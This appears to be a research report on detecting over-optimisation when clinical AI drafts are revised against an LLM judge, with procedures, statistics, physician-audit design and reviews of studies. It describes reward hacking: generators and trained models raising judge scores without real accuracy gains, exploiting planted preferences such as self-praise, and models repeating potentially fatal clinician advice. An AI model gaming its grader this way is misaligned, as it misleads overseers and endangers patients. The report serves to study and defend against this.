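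The work is feasible for a hospital that is serious about using such an agent. Physicians in the study by Croxford and colleagues needed 10 minutes per summary, so grading four drafts of each of 50 cases would take about 33 hours.

The result would apply only to the combination the team tested. A new generator may expose different weaknesses in the same judge, and a revised rubric changes what the generator is optimised to add. Physicians should compare answers to the same cases from early and late versions of the prompt if the loop rewrites a standing prompt, or from early and late in training if it trains a model.

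## Detecting over-optimisation with held-out graders and hidden checks

Physicians can grade only a few drafts per case, but software can grade every one. Revising 400 cases five times each produces 2,400 drafts, including the first ones. Physicians would need 400 hours to grade them at 10 minutes each. A dose calculator would take seconds, and an LLM grader would cost about $120 at the 5 cents per summary that Croxford and colleagues reported. Either tool can show whether the judge score is diverging from true quality, provided its results are never fed back into the revision loop.

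### A procedure for a hospital team

1. Before the first run, the team sets aside cases that nobody has used to write the rubric or tune a prompt. It also writes down how many rounds it will run, which rounds it will compare, and the rule for choosing when the loop should stop.
2. The team runs the loop with the settings it plans to deploy, but sends every case through every round, even after the judge has accepted a draft. It saves each draft with the judge's score and critique.
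3. The hidden check and the held-out grader run only after the loop has finished. Their results go to someone who is not editing the prompts or the rubric.
4. A script removes the round numbers, earlier drafts and critiques, then shuffles all the drafts. A model grader receives each one in a new session, along with the patient's record.
5. The team plots the judge's acceptance rate and the held-out pass rate on the same chart, round by round, with the average length of the drafts underneath.
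6. The team applies the rule it wrote in the first step.

The second step matters because a loop that drops accepted cases leaves only the hard ones for later rounds, so accuracy would appear to fall even if no draft got worse. The fourth step follows from the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, where the judge inflated its grades only when it could see the revision history. Shuffling also protects against a change in the grader. If the provider updated the model after the team graded the first drafts but before it graded the last revisions, the update would look like an effect of revision.

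A stopping rule might be to use the earliest round whose held-out accuracy is within two points of the best, and to investigate the judge if the gap between the two curves has grown by more than ten points. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but writing them down in advance stops the team from choosing a rule that favours the round it already likes.

### An example with 400 cases

Suppose all 400 patients (invented, like the results) need apixaban for atrial fibrillation, and the hidden check is a calculator that knows the correct dose for each:

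| Round | Judge accepts | Dose correct | Judge–truth gap, in points | Wrong doses the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first draft) | 62% | 60% | 2 | 15 of 160 |
| 1 | 74% | 66% | 8 | 40 of 136 |
| 2 | 83% | 69% | 14 | 64 of 124 |
| 3 | 88% | 69% | 19 | 84 of 124 |
| 4 | 91% | 68% | 23 | 100 of 128 |
| 5 | 93% | 66% | 27 | 116 of 136 |

The last column assumes that the judge accepts 97% of correct doses in every round.

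The first two revisions raise the number of patients with the right dose by 36. After round 2, the judge's acceptance rate rises another ten points, but accuracy does not rise. If the hospital issued only the drafts the judge accepted, 6% of issued recommendations would contain a wrong dose at round 0 and 31% at round 5.

Under the stopping rule above, the team selects round 2. The team must also investigate the judge, because the gap has already grown by 12 points. Both parts of the rule are needed because a rule based only on the gap could have stopped the loop while revision was still correcting doses, and one based only on accuracy would not have prompted the team to investigate the judge.

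It is tempting to conclude that the later revisions did harm, because accuracy fell from 69% to 66%. The standard error, which measures how much a percentage would typically vary between samples of this size, shows why that would be premature:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 400 cases, the standard error is 2.3 points at 69% and 2.4 points at 66%. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(2.3² + 2.4²), or about 3.3 points. The 3-point fall is smaller than that, so chance could easily produce it. The rise in the judge's score from 83% to 93% over the same rounds has a standard error of 2.3 points, so it is more than four standard errors from zero, and even the rise from round 3 to round 5 is 2.4 standard errors from zero.

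The team can therefore conclude that the judge's score kept rising without a matching improvement, which is enough to stop the loop. It doesn't yet have enough cases to tell whether revision made the doses worse. It would need nearly 2,000 to bring the standard error of a three-point difference down to 1.5 points.

The false-positive rate rises more steeply in the example than in the published results. Among Zhou's Qwen models, the largest rise was from 44% to 93%. That judge started with a lower rate than a smaller one, which went from 65% to 89%, so a low rate on first drafts is only weak evidence that the rate will stay low under optimisation.

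### Comparing each case with itself

Those standard errors are calculated as if each round used a new sample of patients, but every round covers the same 400 people. The team can do better by counting only the cases whose result changed between rounds 2 and 5. The number of correct doses fell from 276 to 264, so revision introduced 12 more errors than it corrected. It might have introduced 14 and corrected 2, or introduced 46 and corrected 34.

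If revision were as likely to fix a dose as to break one, each changed case would be like a coin toss. The exact sign test gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided:

p = probability of at least b heads in M tosses

Here b is the number of broken doses and M is the number that changed. For 14 broken out of 16, p is about 0.002, and for 46 out of 80, it is about 0.11. The same three-point fall is therefore stronger evidence of harm when fewer doses changed.

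Pairing also gives the team a list of patients whose drafts need review. If the drafts for 14 patients had the right dose at round 2 and the wrong one at round 5, someone can read them to see what changes the judge's critiques recommended.

The team should choose the rounds to compare before seeing the results. If it picks the round with the highest accuracy afterwards, that figure will probably be slightly too high by chance, and some of the later fall will come from that error rather than a real decline.

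Zhou applied a paired test of this kind, McNemar's test, to the five runs in which Gemma-3-12B both wrote and judged answers. In the three runs with inflated grades, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. In those runs, the judge also accepted 75% to 82% of wrong answers, up from 54%, and at least 40% of answers ran into the length limit, up from 14%. The other two runs showed no such increases. Answer length is easy to plot and may give an early hint of over-optimisation, but it is not proof.

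### Why an old calibration stops working

A team might hope to avoid all this by measuring the judge's error rates once, on labelled first drafts, and using them to correct every later score. The usual correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists developed to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which in terms of the judge's true-positive rate (TPR, the share of right answers it accepts) and false-positive rate (FPR) is:

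estimated share correct = (share accepted − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the judge accepts 62% of first drafts when 60% are correct. With a TPR of 0.97, the FPR must be (0.62 − 0.97 × 0.60) / 0.40, or about 0.095. At round 0, the correction then turns the 62% acceptance rate into the true 60%.

By round 5, the FPR has risen to about 0.85. A team that still used the old rate would calculate:

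(0.93 − 0.095) / (0.97 − 0.095) ≈ 0.95

The corrected estimate would be that 95% of the doses were correct, when the true figure is 66%. Although the correction makes the estimate look more scientific, it is further from the truth than the judge's uncorrected 93%.

Published tests of the method vary the share of correct answers but hold the judge's error rates fixed, so they do not cover this problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) simulated calibration sets in which 25% to 75% of answers were correct, with a judge that in every case accepted 90% of right answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) ran a similar test and found an average bias of less than 0.7 points. The estimator handles that kind of change well, but a refinement loop changes the judge's error rates, because the agent revises each answer to address the judge's objections.

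*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a borrowed calibration can make a judge's error much larger. On biology exam questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval entirely in Qwen's favour.

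The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so a judge that does no better than chance scores 0. J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. In the dose example, J falls from about 0.88 at round 0 to 0.12 at round 5, so the judge's ability to grade differs as much between first drafts and last revisions as it does between two models' answers.

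Fiedler recommends calibrating separately for each model, which in a loop would mean calibrating at each round. This removes the bias, but the estimate may be very imprecise. The formula divides by J, so an error of one point in the acceptance rate shifts the estimate by about 1.1 points at round 0 and 8.5 points at round 5. Another method, PPI++, starts from the share of labelled answers that are correct and gives the judge less weight as J falls. In the biology comparison it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. When a judge is this poor, it is sensible to stop using its scores to estimate accuracy.

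Detecting that a calibration is out of date takes far fewer labels than replacing it. *Causal Judge Evaluation* tests whether a calibration still holds before applying it, and a hospital could do the same with a small sample from the last round. Of 30 drafts with wrong doses, the judge would accept about 3 at the old rate and about 26 at the new one.

### Choosing a hidden check

The apixaban calculator can grade all 400 cases because every patient takes the same drug for the same condition. Most agents do more varied work, and no single check covers it:

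| Hidden check | What it tests well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Doses and scores with a fixed rule | Whether the rule applies, and everything else in the draft |
| Known diagnosis | The main conclusion of a difficult case | Bad reasoning, and bad treatment after a correct diagnosis |
| Seeded error | Whether the judge notices a particular mistake | Mistakes nobody thought of planting |
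| Grader from another model family | The whole document | Mistakes that both models make |

To check the agent against a known diagnosis, the team takes a past case that a biopsy, scan or operation later settled, and gives the agent only the record up to the time of the decision. The main practical risk is a leak, since the agent can copy the answer from a single later note that names the disease. The final diagnosis may also be wrong, or one that no doctor could have made that early. When comparing the agent's diagnosis with the final one, matching standard diagnosis codes is safer than asking a model whether two names mean the same thing, because automated judges in *CLExEval* confused two similar diagnoses.

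Seeded errors test the judge directly. The team takes drafts that clinicians have approved and changes one fact in each, for example by raising a dose, deleting an allergy or listing a stopped medicine as current. It mixes these with unaltered copies, because a judge that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect result. The share of altered drafts that the judge accepts is its false-positive rate for that kind of error, including errors no calculator could find. (The altered drafts must stay in a test system, well away from real patients' records.)

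The same method can test whether better writing makes the judge miss errors. The team could insert a 5 mg dose into both the first draft and the fifth revision for each of 50 patients who need 2.5 mg. If the judge catches the error in 45 of the first drafts but only 20 of the fifth revisions, the better writing around it probably changed the verdict.

But the errors people plant may differ from those that survive in a loop, which are the ones its judge misses. On 255 of Zhou's maths problems, three judges from different families all accepted a wrong answer after training, although they had not all accepted the model's earlier answer. On 117 of these, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer. These mistakes arose during training, so a list drawn up beforehand would be unlikely to contain them. A judge that catches every seeded error may therefore still miss most of the errors in its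 own loop.

A held-out grader from another model family can read the whole document, but its curve may rise along with the judge's. Zhou's error rates can be used to calculate the share of answers that two such graders would have accepted while real accuracy stayed at about 20%. Gemma-3-12B's share would have risen from about 81% to 93%, which looks like independent confirmation of progress. Llama-3.1-8B's would have risen from about 54% to 58%. A flat held-out curve is a warning sign when the judge's curve is rising. If both rise, the team learns much less, because real accuracy may still be flat.

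When a task has a definite answer, the held-out grader should work out its own answer before grading. In Zhou's experiments, this cut the share of wrong answers that Llama accepted to 3.5% and raised its J from 0.08 to 0.91.

For the apixaban agent, it would be reasonable to run the calculator on every case, seed errors for allergies and stopped medicines, and use a grader from another model family for the rest of the document. Planted cases that no agent can legitimately pass, such as Wahi's, instead reveal leaked answers.

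### How a held-out set wears out

A hidden check stays independent only while nobody uses it to make choices. Suppose the team tries several rubrics and keeps the version with the highest accuracy on the 400 cases. Those cases have then influenced the agent, even though neither the generator nor the judge had access to the correct doses, and the chosen version will probably be more accurate on them than on new patients.

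Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured this effect with a language model that proposed changes to a program for classifying land cover, up to eight in each of 200 rounds. The simplest method adopted whichever change gained most on the same 2,000 test examples. Over 30 runs, 75 of the changes it adopted, or nearly one in five, brought no improvement or made the program worse on 50,000 examples that no method had used. With 10,000 test examples, it still made 71 such mistakes.

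The damage was modest, however. The final program's true improvement was 7.04 points, and the reused examples overstated it by 0.43. A method that made no false adoptions achieved almost the same improvement, 7.02 points. In a hospital, the stronger argument for avoiding useless changes is that somebody has to review and document each one.

That method, REUSE, compares each proposed change with the current version using the same sign test as above. The model that proposes changes receives only the decision on whether each one was adopted, never the score or which cases failed. REUSE also requires more evidence as decisions accumulate, because each decision reveals a little about the test set. If a team tests one proposal per round, limits the chance of any false adoption to 5%, and assigns half of that allowance to the sign test, the first change could pass by fixing eight cases and breaking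 none. By the tenth round, if the team had already adopted three changes, the next would have to fix 23 cases and break none.

Few hospital teams could meet that standard with 400 cases, and it may be stricter than they need. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews research on public test sets reused by many groups. In one study, accuracy dropped on newly collected data, but improvements on the old data largely carried over to the new data, which suggests reuse was not the main cause of the drop.

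The harm seems to depend on how much of the test set ends up in the agent. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) describes a search over prompts, some of which contained validation examples with their answers. Prompts that reused more of these examples had inflated validation accuracy and did poorly on new examples. There was no inflation on an easier task, where every prompt already got everything right. A team that pastes failed cases into the agent's instructions therefore takes a much bigger risk than one that only learns whether a new version passed.

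*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends freezing the shortlist of candidates once the search is over, then choosing the winner on one set of items and measuring it on another. In the dose example, the team could choose the stopping round on 200 cases and report accuracy on the other 200. The standard error at 69% would rise from 2.3 to 3.3 points, which is acceptable because the cases used to report accuracy would have played no part in choosing the round. The team should also log every use of the set and replace the cases after a few rounds of changes.

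### A warning sign inside the model

Two automated detectors from 2026 need no correct answers at run time. Both monitor a model during training, so neither directly applies to an agent revising a recommendation for one patient.

Mahmoud and colleagues call theirs the self-internalization gap. The idea is that a model which has really learned what a rubric asks for should write much the same answer whether or not it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, the model in training receives 300 prompts with their rubrics attached and writes ten answers to each. The researchers then calculate how probable the same model finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

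gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

If an answer averages −0.8 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −1.3 − (−0.8) = −0.5. As the model learns the rubric, the gap moves towards zero. If the gap stops moving or widens, the model has stopped learning the rubric, regardless of the judge's score.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the score from the held-out panel of three frontier models at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked (came closest to zero) within 100 training steps of the panel score's peak. With the weak judge on medical prompts, the two peaked on the same step for the 7B and 14B models, and the gap peaked 75 steps earlier for the 32B model. The weak judge's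 own score did not indicate when the panel's score peaked.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked two other explanations for the gap closing. The answers written with the rubric could have got worse, but the panel's scores for them stayed high and stable. Longer answers could have distorted the probabilities, but answers lengthened most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

The practical benefit was small in these runs. Across the three model sizes, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping where the judge's score peaked. Each setting had only one training run.

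The method needs the model's token probabilities for a given text, which a hospital that rents a closed model may not be able to get. More importantly, it measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it cannot detect a bad rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of the medical run, yet the panel mostly preferred the original model's answers when grading without the rubric. In a run-time loop, the signal would not change, because revision does not update the model's weights.

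### Planting a bias and looking for it in the logs

It is hard to test a detector when nobody knows when over-optimisation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by causing it deliberately. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric, and the other looks only for a planted feature, such as a particular phrase:

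reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The model in training receives only the total score, while the researchers can see both of its parts. They consider hacking to have begun once the two scores have clearly separated and the feature has become common among the highest-scoring answers. They try 12 combinations of thresholds for these criteria and take the training step identified most often as the start of hacking.

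They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks, with four planted preferences for each. The model exploited the preference in six of the eight runs. In the other two, it apparently never found the preference, probably because the rewarded feature was rare in that kind of answer.

Wang and colleagues then built an agent that reads the training logs. It sees each step's prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate parts of the reward. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the model has started to exploit, counts how often that feature appears, and narrows down when the count began to rise. These are the results for the medical runs:

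| Planted preference | Step when hacking began | Step the agent reported | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Not tested | 47.4 |
| Warm or blessing phrases | 68 | 75 | 43.2 |
| Set closing phrases, such as "feel free" | 91 | 86 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 454 | 36.1 |

The preference for self-praise left the model scoring below the 42.8 it had before training. This preference was also the last to appear. Wang and colleagues found that a model exploits a feature sooner if that feature already tends to occur in good answers. Sentences praising the answer don't fit naturally into health advice the way a friendly closing line does. A run that shows no sign of over-optimisation after 400 steps can therefore still develop it later.

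The agent's estimate of when the hacking began was off by at most seven steps in each of the three medical runs. Its errors across all six hacked runs totalled 120 steps, but 82 of those came from one run in which the change was so gradual that the thresholds gave starting points 142 steps apart. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs had total errors of 198 to 420 steps.

A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alarm in any of the medical runs, and showing it the scores did not help. A friendly closing line looks harmless in a single answer, and only a comparison across steps shows that nearly every answer now has one. In an exploratory run with a different model, the log-reading agent compared little more than the first and last steps and placed the start of hacking at step 631 instead of 116. A hospital team that saves only the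 first and last drafts would also have trouble working out when the hacking began.

The method costs about 5 cents per run, and people can also do it by hand. Someone reading the loop's logs could pick a feature that seems more common in late drafts, such as reassurance or a list of warnings, count it in every round, and read the drafts from around the time the count began to rise sharply.

The agent's false alarm rate is unknown because all six runs in the test contained hacking. The evaluation left out the two runs in which the model never exploited the planted preference, which would have been an obvious check. The agent was also better at finding when the change happened than at identifying what had changed. It reported the preference for closing phrases as a general increase in length, although it cited the right phrase as evidence.

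Every planted preference was for something visible in the answer's wording or layout, which suits an agent that counts patterns. A wrong apixaban dose would be much harder to find this way, because "5 mg twice daily" is the correct dose for most patients.

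## Detecting over-optimisation with physician audits

In a physician audit, clinicians conduct a blinded review of a planned sample of the loop's outputs. A physician with the patient's record doesn't need to compare thousands of drafts to see that 5 mg twice daily is too much for the 82-year-old. The audit should concentrate on what software can't assess.

For example, a clinician can judge whether the patient should take an anticoagulant at all. They can also notice that the history includes a symptom nobody reported, or that the plan depends on weekly blood tests the patient can't travel to.

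Some faults are hard for people to spot too. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it warns that reviewers may find omissions particularly difficult, because they have to notice what is missing.

### Which cases to review

The audit needs to include a random sample of all the cases the agent handles. If the generator, the judge and the held-out grader all make the same mistake, nothing will flag the case, so physicians will find the mistake only if the case is sampled at random.

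Even a core with no harmful errors leaves some uncertainty about the cases nobody reviewed. The upper 95% limit is the highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample of *n* cases one time in twenty:

(1 − limit)ⁿ = 0.05, so limit ≈ 3 / n

For 300 cases the limit is about 1%. The table gives the one-sided upper limits for other results:

| Cases reviewed | No harmful errors | One | Three |
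|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

An audit that finds no harmful errors in 50 cases is therefore compatible with a harmful error in one of every 18 patients. Auditing 300 cases at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours of physician time. The limits assume that reviewers recognise every harmful error. If they recognise only four in five, the upper limit on the error rate for 300 clean cases rises to about 1.2%.

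The team should then add cases where over-optimisation is most likely or would do most damage:

- Cases where the judge score rose most between the first draft and the final version.
- Cases where graders disagree. Strong models often do: *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had three of them, from different families, grade 2,039 pairs of health answers in which one answer contained an inserted error, and their results varied.
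- Cases where a mistake could be severe, such as those involving anticoagulants, insulin or small children.

These extra cases would make the agent look worse than it is if the team simply added them to the total. Each reviewed case therefore needs a weight, which is the number of cases it represents:

weight = cases in the group / cases reviewed in the group

Suppose the agent handled 10,000 cases, of which 1,000 met at least one of the three conditions. The random core of 300 happens to include 30 of these priority cases and 270 ordinary ones. The team reviews another 170 priority cases, chosen at random, and finds:

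| Group | All cases | Reviewed | Harmful errors | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 5 |
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 270 | 3 | 33.3 |

The unweighted rate is 23 out of 470, or 4.9%. The weighted rate is (20 × 5 + 3 × 33.3) / 10,000, or 2.0%. The extra reviews lower the standard error to about 0.6 points, from the 0.8 that the core alone would give for the same rate. More usefully, they give the team many more errors to learn from, since a core of 300 would probably have included about three of the 20 in the priority group.

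One more error among the ordinary cases would raise the estimate by a third of a point, so the team shouldn't make too much of small changes between audits.

### How AI advice sways physicians

If reviewers read the agent's recommendation before forming their own view, they may approve its reasoning instead of judging its decision. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this risk in Pakistan. The 44 physicians in the trial had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's advice. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

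Physicians who received error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The difference after adjustment was 14 percentage points. The study had no group without AI, so part of the difference may reflect the loss of good advice rather than damage from bad advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit and harm of AI advice separately. They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI system's answer with citations and let them revise. The physicians corrected 110 of their answers and changed 23 from right to wrong, so the system helped overall.

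Physicians were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when at least one citation seemed to support the system's wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without such a citation, but in only 8 of 23 with one. The numbers are small, and the questions with a convincing citation for a wrong answer may have been harder. Still, judge feedback that calls for more evidence will push a generator towards adding citations, which could make physicians less likely to reject its wrong decisions.

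Experience only partly protects physicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

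The effect can be much smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped a correct estimate for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' referrals, a classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had its help from notes by those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, although physicians could accept an occasional wrong suggestion without making their notes look different overall.

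### What reviewers should see, and when

Reviewers should therefore decide what they would do for the patient before they see anything the agent wrote. For each case:

1. A coordinator prepares the record as it stood when the decision was due, without later notes.
2. The reviewer writes down a treatment, a dose, any tests and the follow-up. The audit software locks this answer.
3. The reviewer sees the decisions from the first draft and the final version, labelled A and B in random order. The scores, critiques and reasoning stay hidden.
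4. The reviewer answers the questions about the decision and possible harm.
5. The reviewer reads both full texts, notes any invented or missing facts, and rates the writing. Reviewers can change their earlier answers at this point, but the software keeps the originals.

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered before seeing the AI's advice, and many still changed their minds, so the software has to keep the first answer. Writing an answer first also helps reviewers catch omissions. A reviewer who has written "repeat kidney test within a week" is more likely to notice that neither draft mentions one.

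Physicians do not necessarily make better decisions when they decide before seeing an AI's opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 US physicians to see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% overall and the others 82%, which was not a significant difference, but the first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. This is a reasonable argument for letting the AI go first when treating patients, but an audit is meant to compare the agent with someone it hasn't influenced.

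Physicians can also influence the model. Everett and colleagues noticed that their AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, seemed to follow what the clinician had entered. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. When models saw an expert's plan, the share of runs that included at least three of its next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

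Models also repeated bad advice from a simulated inexperienced clinician. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the planned steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, and GPT-5 with high reasoning repeated 25.9%. The agent and any model grader must therefore finish before they receive the reviewer's answer. Similarly, if the record already contains the treating doctor's plan, the agent's agreement with that doctor proves little.

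Hiding the round number may not hide which draft came last, because final versions are often longer. Step 3 reduces this problem by showing only the decisions. At the end, the team can also ask reviewers to guess which version was final. If they are right much more than half the time, the ratings of the full texts are not really blind.

### What to ask

The form should keep the decision apart from the prose:

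| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Do A and B lead to different decisions? | Yes, no |
| Which would you accept for this patient? | A, B, both, neither |
| What harm could follow from each? | None, mild, moderate, severe, death |
| Does either text invent or omit something important? | Free text |
| How clear and useful is each text? | 1 to 5 |

The harm scale adds "none" to the tiers that Lopez and colleagues took from the World Health Organization. Reviewers also need a "neither" option, because without it they would have to choose between two drafts that both recommend 5 mg.

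Suppose the judge score rose in 270 of the 300 core cases. After removing the blinding, the team finds that the decision changed in 48 of those 270. It improved in 30, got worse in 12, and moved between two acceptable options in 6. In the other 222 cases, the decision stayed the same.

Some of those 222 revisions may still have been worthwhile, and the answers to the last two questions should show whether they were. The loop corrected more decisions than it made worse, but the 12 it made worse need separate attention.

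### When physicians disagree

Careful physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. The criterion they were applying explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points, so a hospital is unlikely to resolve disagreement among its reviewers by replacing the strictest one.

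Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on the borderline ones. This is partly built into the measure, because the physicians' own verdicts determined which answers counted as borderline. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, but an audit can fix this by giving reviewers the full record.

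Disagreement matters most when harmful errors are rare. Suppose 1% of the agent's decisions are harmful, and a reviewer recognises 80% of them but also flags 3% of safe decisions. In 300 cases, the reviewer would flag about two harmful decisions and nine safe ones. The apparent rate of harmful decisions would be 3.8%, nearly four times the true rate.

A second physician should therefore review every flagged case without knowing it was flagged, and a third should settle any disagreement. The second physician should also review a random sample of unflagged cases, mixed in with the flagged ones. Otherwise the process could remove errors from the count but not add any that the first reviewer missed.

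### Turning complaints into criteria

An audit form covers only what its designers thought to ask about. Clinicians who use an agent every day notice other faults, and two AI scribe companies have tried to turn clinicians' complaints into criteria for an LLM judge.

Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *From Feedback to Checklists*, started with comments and star ratings from about 22,000 encounters. A language model turned the comments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the note gives a follow-up plan for each problem. To test each question, the researchers rewrote ten good notes to fail it, and dropped the question if the judge caught fewer than 70% of the failures. The final checklist had 25 questions. In 109 pairs of notes, it scored the ones clinicians preferred significantly higher, but a checklist written without the feedback did not.

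Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) object in *Objectify, Don't Delete* that this filter discards some of the most common complaints. Clinicians often complain about several faults at once, for example that "content is in the wrong section", which a judge can't reliably check with a yes or no. They instead divide such a complaint into narrow questions, such as whether a sentence in the patient's history contains a treatment plan.

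They tested both versions on public reference notes with one misplaced sentence planted in each. With the broad question, the judge found all 126 planted sentences but also flagged 28 of the 40 unaltered notes. With the narrow questions, it found 109, and each question flagged between 2% and 26% of the unaltered notes. Part of that improvement came from more detailed instructions. When the instructions were equally detailed, the narrow questions were still better on average at individual checks, but the broad question was better at deciding whether a note had any fault at all. A team could reasonably use the broad question to choose notes for an audit and the narrow ones to show reviewers where to look.

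The judges had much more trouble finding real faults than planted ones. When Gupta and colleagues checked the same judges against misplaced content that clinicians had marked, the judges found only 13% of it. The clinicians often meant a different kind of misplacement from the one the judges looked for, which is another reason not to rely on planted errors alone.

In the same study, three clinicians divided up the 40 reference notes and labelled every sentence without seeing the judge's output. An adjudicator then ruled on all 430 disagreements between the clinicians and the judge. This raised the number of sentences with invented or distorted content from 44 to 102, and the number of wrongly omitted facts from 334 to 368.

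The judge may have found dozens of errors that careful clinicians had missed. But the adjudicator knew which verdict was the judge's and may have deferred to it, for the reasons discussed above. When another clinician independently relabelled ten of the notes, chance-corrected agreement with the first labels was 0.61 for omissions and only 0.41 for invented content. This clinician marked more faults than the first, which is some evidence that the first labels missed errors.

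In an audit, the adjudicator should see the judge's and the physician's verdicts unlabelled, with the evidence for each. The audit should also include cases where the two agreed, since both may be wrong. If the team then adds a complaint to the loop's rubric, the generator will start optimising for it, so physicians still need to check whether the underlying problem has gone away.

### Signals from daily use

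Once an agent is in use, doctors' reactions and patients' health provide further evidence. These signals cost less than an audit, but all of them have other possible causes:

| Signal | Typical delay | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to drafts | Hours | House style, or doctors reading less carefully |
| Rejected recommendations | Hours | Workload and trust in the agent |
| User ratings | Days | Which doctors bother to rate |
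| Incident reports | Weeks or months | Awareness of the reporting system |
| Patient outcomes | Months or years | Other treatment, sicker patients, chance |

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always had to edit AI-drafted replies before sending them. Researchers commonly measure this editing by edit distance, which counts how much of the text changed. This can be very misleading about safety, because correcting "5 mg" to "2.5 mg" adds two characters, while deleting a harmless paragraph of lifestyle advice removes hundreds. A team should count changes to drugs, doses, diagnoses and follow-up separately from other edits.

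A fall in edits is also ambiguous, because the drafts may have improved or may have become so fluent that doctors stopped checking them. An audit of unedited drafts can distinguish between the two.

Ratings are also a weak guide to a note's faults. Gupta and colleagues examined 1,446 notes from daily use and found that notes in which their judges counted more faults had only slightly lower ratings (correlation −0.15). By the judges' count, top-rated notes still omitted about 21% of the relevant facts.

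Incident reports depend on people knowing where to send them. The UK's Yellow Card scheme collects reports of problems with medicines and medical devices, but many clinicians don't know that it already covers AI devices, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. A hospital that trains its staff to report may therefore see more incidents reported even as its agent gets safer.

Patient outcomes matter most, but they are usually the least useful measure for detecting over-optimisation. Suppose 2% of patients on the correct apixaban dose have a major bleed within a year, compared with 3% of those on twice the recommended dose (both figures are invented). If the loop gives 5% of patients the double dose, the overall rate rises from 2.00% to 2.05%. A study would need about 1.2 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A physician reading 100 of the recommendations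 would expect to find five wrong doses.

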